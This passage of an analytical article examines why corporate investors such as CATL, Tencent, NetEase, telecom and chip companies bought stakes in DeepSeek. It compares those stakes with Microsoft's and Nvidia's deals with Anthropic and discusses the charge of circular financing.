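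Founders were wary of those competitors. Companies with complementary products got a larger share of board seats than competitors did, even after the researchers adjusted for how much each had invested. Competitors also paid higher prices for their shares. The study covers only start-ups that went public, and founders of start-ups that failed or were acquired may have made different bargains.

CATL has no product that competes with DeepSeek's, so on this evidence it might have expected a board seat. But Liang gave no votes to any of the companies in his partnerships. This made competitors safer to admit, since without votes they can't steer DeepSeek away from their own markets.

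DeepSeek's corporate investors seem to have paid the same price per share within each round, so price does not distinguish them either, and the amounts they bought are more informative. CATL itself invested about 1.5 billion yuan in the second round, excluding money from Zeng's company and the outside partners. vivo, Midea and Meituan each invested about 3 billion, judging by the percentages that 杨 lists. DeepSeek rationed its shares, so these figures partly reflect how much it allowed each company to buy. Still, CATL itself does not stand out among the industrial investors the way the headlines suggested.

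### Tencent

Tencent has more uses for DeepSeek's models than CATL does. Before it invested, it had connected them to its AI assistant, Yuanbao, and to WeChat's search, as 象先志 reported in June. WeChat and QQ, Tencent's older messaging service, have around a billion users, but Tencent's own model, Hunyuan, had been mediocre and lagged behind DeepSeek and ByteDance's Doubao. Hamlin added that Tencent was trying to catch up in building AI agents into WeChat.

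Tencent also sells access to DeepSeek's models through its cloud business. This market could become large. 象先志 cites a Citi forecast that selling the use of models will bring in more than half of Alibaba Cloud's revenue by the 2031 financial year. But competition is severe. China AI Dispatch (2026), an English-language newsletter, reported that Tencent Cloud cut its price for DeepSeek's V4 by 97.5 percent in early June. After the cut, text that its servers had already processed cost 0.025 yuan per million tokens.

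None of this required a stake, because DeepSeek's models are open-weight. China AI Dispatch describes the investment as insurance for Tencent against the weakness of its own model. The insurance is incomplete because Tencent has no votes and can't stop DeepSeek from closing its best models or working more closely with a competitor. If DeepSeek did either, Tencent would lose the use of the models but would still own about 4 percent of DeepSeek, and so benefit from any profit the models made.

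Tencent doesn't fit neatly into Hellmann's scheme, because DeepSeek complements WeChat and Tencent's cloud but is a substitute for Hunyuan. Hunyuan is by far the least important of the three to Tencent, so the company probably gains more than it loses when DeepSeek improves. Alibaba would be a harder case because its Qwen models compete directly with DeepSeek's for business customers. China AI Dispatch writes that DeepSeek reportedly turned Alibaba away, which would fit the caution that Masulis and Nahata found among founders.

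Tencent can also afford to be wrong about DeepSeek. Its two DeepSeek purchases add up to about 3 billion dollars, and it spent close to 200 billion dollars on stakes in other companies over the past decade, according to Hamlin. It also does not need to know which developer will build the best model, because it owns part of more than one. DoNews, a Chinese technology news site, names Tencent among the investors that had put more than 5 billion yuan into StepFun, another Chinese model developer, by February 2026.

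### JD.com and NetEase

According to 象先志, it is obvious why internet companies invest in model developers. Their businesses are already digital, so they must either rebuild them around AI models or lose them to others who use the models.

JD.com could use a language model to answer shoppers' questions, and NetEase could use one to write dialogue for game characters. But like Tencent, they can do this without owning shares. A stake helps more with the second danger, that a new competitor uses AI to take their customers. If that competitor paid DeepSeek to use its models, the two companies would get back a little of what they had lost.

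Masulis and Nahata describe this kind of hedging among established companies, which often invest in technologies that threaten their own products. However, the protection depends on the size of the stake. JD.com paid 3 billion yuan for a stake that is now about 0.7 percent of DeepSeek. If DeepSeek's value rose by a trillion yuan, JD.com would gain about 7 billion, which would offset little of the lost business if AI shopping agents had meanwhile drawn buyers away from its shops.

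JD.com is not among the direct partners in the second round, held in the autumn, although it may have invested through someone else's fund. NetEase put in about 2.5 billion yuan, when about 0.9 billion would have been enough to keep its percentage. NetEase has no power equipment to sell to DeepSeek, yet it added more of its own money than CATL appears to have done, so CATL's decision to invest again doesn't need a battery-related explanation.

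Companies that only wanted to profit from Chinese AI could instead buy shares in Zhipu or MiniMax, which both listed in Hong Kong earlier in 2026, and sell them the next day. China AI Dispatch reports that Zhipu's market value reached 800 billion Hong Kong dollars (about 690 billion yuan) on 29 May. That was nearly twice the valuation at which investors bought into DeepSeek in June. DeepSeek's shares should have been cheaper, because they carried no votes and reportedly could not be sold for five years. Even so, an investor who thought DeepSeek was at least as good a company as Zhipu had a simple financial reason to accept Liang's terms.

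### Phone makers, carmakers and telecom companies

StepFun's business with phone makers shows how much a manufacturer and a model developer can help each other through ordinary sales, which don't require the manufacturer to own shares. By early 2026, StepFun's models were in more than 42 million phones from makers including OPPO, Honor and ZTE, according to 虎嗅网. The phone makers got AI features for their customers, and StepFun got users it could hardly have found alone, since its own assistant app has only about 506,000 monthly users and ranks 33rd.

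The arrangement has drawbacks for both sides. StepFun has to agree with each manufacturer what its model may do on the phone and which apps it may use. In October it began selling its own phone for 3,999 yuan, on which it can decide these things itself. This made it a competitor of the phone makers that had bought its models.

vivo's investment in DeepSeek could be protection against something similar. If DeepSeek ever sold its own devices, vivo would share in the profits. It could not prevent the sale, because it has no votes, and its roughly half a percent of DeepSeek would replace little of the income it might lose. A long supply contract would probably protect it better.

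The carmaker Geely is a useful comparison because it has dealt with two developers. It exhibited jointly with StepFun at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in July 2025, according to DoNews. In the autumn of 2026 it invested about 1 billion yuan in DeepSeek. That stake may lead to joint work in time, but Geely was already working with StepFun more than a year before the investment.

The two state-owned telecom companies could hope to become DeepSeek's suppliers. China Mobile invested about 8 billion yuan and China Telecom about 3 billion. Both run data centres, and DeepSeek plans to lease part of its new capacity. A lease would be worth far more than a battery order, since the tenant pays for the building and its power supply every year. 杨 covers all 31 direct partners but mentions no lease or supply contract for any of them.

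Some investors make computer parts. GigaDevice, which designs memory chips, invested about 1.5 billion yuan, and an associated investment firm about 3.5 billion. According to 智东西, the memory manufacturer CXMT and its chairman, Zhu Yiming, also invested, much as CATL and Zeng did. AI servers use a lot of memory, so these companies would gain from a boom in computing. But DeepSeek reportedly plans to buy finished AI chips from Huawei, which would normally choose the memory that goes with them. DeepSeek would then not choose the memory supplier, just as it does not choose the battery supplier when a landlord or an energy company does.

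Huawei is DeepSeek's largest known prospective supplier, apparently because it makes the chips DeepSeek needs and can buy in China, rather than because of any investment. The chips DeepSeek reportedly wants from it would cost about 20 times as much as four hours of battery storage for a one-gigawatt site. Yet Huawei is neither on the published list of first-round investors nor among the direct partners in the second round.

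Other corporate investors have no apparent prospect of selling anything to DeepSeek. 杨 reports that thirteen listed companies, including the bubble tea seller Mixue, put money into the Monolith fund that took part in the second round. Mixue presumably wanted a profit, which the luggage maker Korrun said was its own aim. A manufacturer's presence among the investors is not enough to show that it had an industrial reason to invest.

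### Anthropic's investors and suppliers

The American deals went further. Anthropic (2025) announced in November 2025 that Nvidia would invest up to 10 billion dollars in it and Microsoft up to 5 billion. In the same statement, it committed to buying 30 billion dollars' worth of computing from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and planned to use up to a gigawatt of computing capacity built on Nvidia's newest systems.

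The sales promised to Microsoft were six times its maximum investment. At a 16 percent profit margin, the rate estimated for CATL's storage batteries, Microsoft would earn 4.8 billion dollars from them, almost as much as its full investment. It could then break even on the stake even if the shares became nearly worthless. Computing may be more or less profitable than batteries, but the order is large enough to matter at almost any reasonable margin.

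To match the promise Microsoft got, DeepSeek would have had to order 30 billion yuan of batteries in return for the 5 billion that CATL's group invested in June. That would equip 15 one-gigawatt data centres with four hours of storage each, but DeepSeek has raised only enough money to build about one. Liang could not have offered CATL such a bargain, because DeepSeek doesn't need enough batteries.

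Nvidia's agreement also covers engineering. Anthropic is to adapt its models to run efficiently on Nvidia's chips, while Nvidia designs future chips with Anthropic's work in mind. Each change makes it more expensive for Anthropic to switch suppliers, much as in the model where an investor shapes a start-up's product. CATL and DeepSeek could cooperate on power supply in a similar way, but they have not announced plans to do so.

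Amazon remained Anthropic's main cloud provider and training partner after the agreements. Axios' *Anthropic lands $15 billion investment from Microsoft, Nvidia* (2025) noted that the deal made Claude, Anthropic's model, the only leading model available on all three big American clouds. Like Tencent, Microsoft develops its own models while selling someone else's, but unlike Tencent, it received an order from the developer it invested in.

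Amazon and Google, which both make AI chips that compete with Nvidia's, had invested in Anthropic earlier. On a podcast, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was asked why Anthropic used so many of Amazon's and Google's chips when Nvidia's were so good. According to 刘, Huang answered that Anthropic had once needed billions of dollars, and that Google and Amazon supplied the money when Nvidia did not yet understand how important such investments were. Huang called this a mistake in his investment strategy.

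Huang's explanation is the best support for the idea that a stake can bring a supplier orders. It calls for some caution because he lost the business to competitors and would rather blame his investment strategy than his chips. The investors' chips may also have been cheaper or easier to get. But if Huang is right, the investments won orders because Anthropic had trouble raising that much money elsewhere.

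DeepSeek, by contrast, had more investment offers than it wanted in 2026, so an additional investor could not ask for much in return. A battery maker might have obtained a supply promise from a developer that badly needed money, but Liang did not want outside investors in earlier years, when they might have had more leverage.

### The charge that the money travels in a circle

Nvidia has invested in many AI companies, and a common criticism of these deals is that Nvidia is paying for its own sales. Nvidia invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Microsoft for computing, and Microsoft uses part of the payment to buy chips from Nvidia. Nvidia then reports the sale as demand for its products.

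A company's reported profit could mislead shareholders when it invests in a developer that spends the money on the company's own products. For example, a chip maker might invest 10 million dollars in a developer, which spends all of it on chips that cost the chip maker 4 million to make. The chip maker would report sales of 10 million and a profit of 6 million, and it would also own the developer's shares. But it would have spent 14 million in cash and received only 10 million. It would be 6 million better off if the shares kept their value, and 4 million worse off if they became worthless.

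The danger grows when many suppliers invest in their customers at once. Their sales all depend on the same few developers, and a fall in AI spending would reduce both their orders and the value of their stakes. Shareholders who took rising sales as a sign of strong demand would then find out how much of it the suppliers had financed.

A supplier may also support a failing customer for too long. Arping and Falconieri (2009), in *Strategic versus Financial Investors*, argue that strategic aims make it harder for an investor to carry out a threat to stop funding a poorly performing start-up. Unlike an investment firm, a supplier that stops funding a customer also loses sales, so it may keep funding the start-up even when the shares look hopeless. If the start-up's managers expect this, they have less reason to control their spending.

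The main reply is that Anthropic has paying customers, and most of the money in the supposed circle can come from them. China AI Dispatch put Anthropic's annualized sales at 47 billion dollars in June 2026, up from 9 billion in December. At that rate, it takes less than eight months to bring in the 30 billion dollars it committed to spend on Azure, though it has other costs. Nvidia and Microsoft had promised at most 15 billion, so even if Anthropic spent all of that on Azure, it would have to find the other half elsewhere.

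Suppliers in other industries also lend to their customers, and this is generally accepted if the customers can repay. Investing in a model developer that is also a customer is sound if the developer's own sales eventually cover what it bought. Anthropic's sales make that fairly likely for Anthropic, but they are weak evidence about developers with smaller sales and equally large plans.

DeepSeek could not easily give the same reply. Its sales are tiny compared with the money it has raised, so it will pay the suppliers of its first data centre almost entirely with investors' money. Critics could fairly accuse a supplier that had also invested heavily of funding its own orders.

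The accusation of circular financing would not fit CATL well, because little of the money could return to it. If DeepSeek built a one-gigawatt site and gave CATL the whole battery order, CATL would receive about 2 billion yuan of the 15 billion that its group invested. The other 13 billion would go to Huawei, builders, DeepSeek's staff and others. Because DeepSeek would spend so little on batteries, CATL also gets little strategic benefit from the stake.

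### Contractual, probable and speculative gains

The table sorts the investors' gains by how certain each one is. A gain is contractual if a published or reported agreement provides for it. It is probable if the two companies already work together or people close to the deal say they will, and speculative if it rests only on what the two businesses could do for each other.

| Investor | Developer | Contractual | Probable | Speculative |
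|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Anthropic | 30 billion dollars of cloud orders | More customers for Azure and Copilot, its AI assistant | – |
| Nvidia | Anthropic | Up to a gigawatt of capacity using its chips; joint engineering | Chips better suited to other AI developers | – |
| Tencent | DeepSeek | A share of the partnership's earnings | Closer cooperation on WeChat and Yuanbao | Orders for its cloud business |
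| JD.com and NetEase | DeepSeek | A share of the partnership's earnings | – | Better products; some protection against new competitors |
| China Mobile and China Telecom | DeepSeek | A share of the partnership's earnings | – | Leases in their data centres |
| CATL | DeepSeek | A share of the partnership's earnings | A hearing when DeepSeek plans its power supply | Battery orders; help with research |

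Tencent's cooperation with DeepSeek belongs in the middle column because it began before the investment and benefits both companies. 杨 also reports that some internet platforms in the second round will work with DeepSeek, but doesn't name them. If JD.com or NetEase is among them, its product gains would move up to the middle column.

CATL is in the middle column because Liang wanted investors who could help DeepSeek industrially. Having chosen the world's largest battery maker, he would probably ask it for advice about batteries. Giving that advice would have some value for CATL, but it would not mean that a sale was close.

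CATL has sought firm commitments from customers in other deals, such as its offer of cheaper lithium to carmakers and its supply agreement with HyperStrong.
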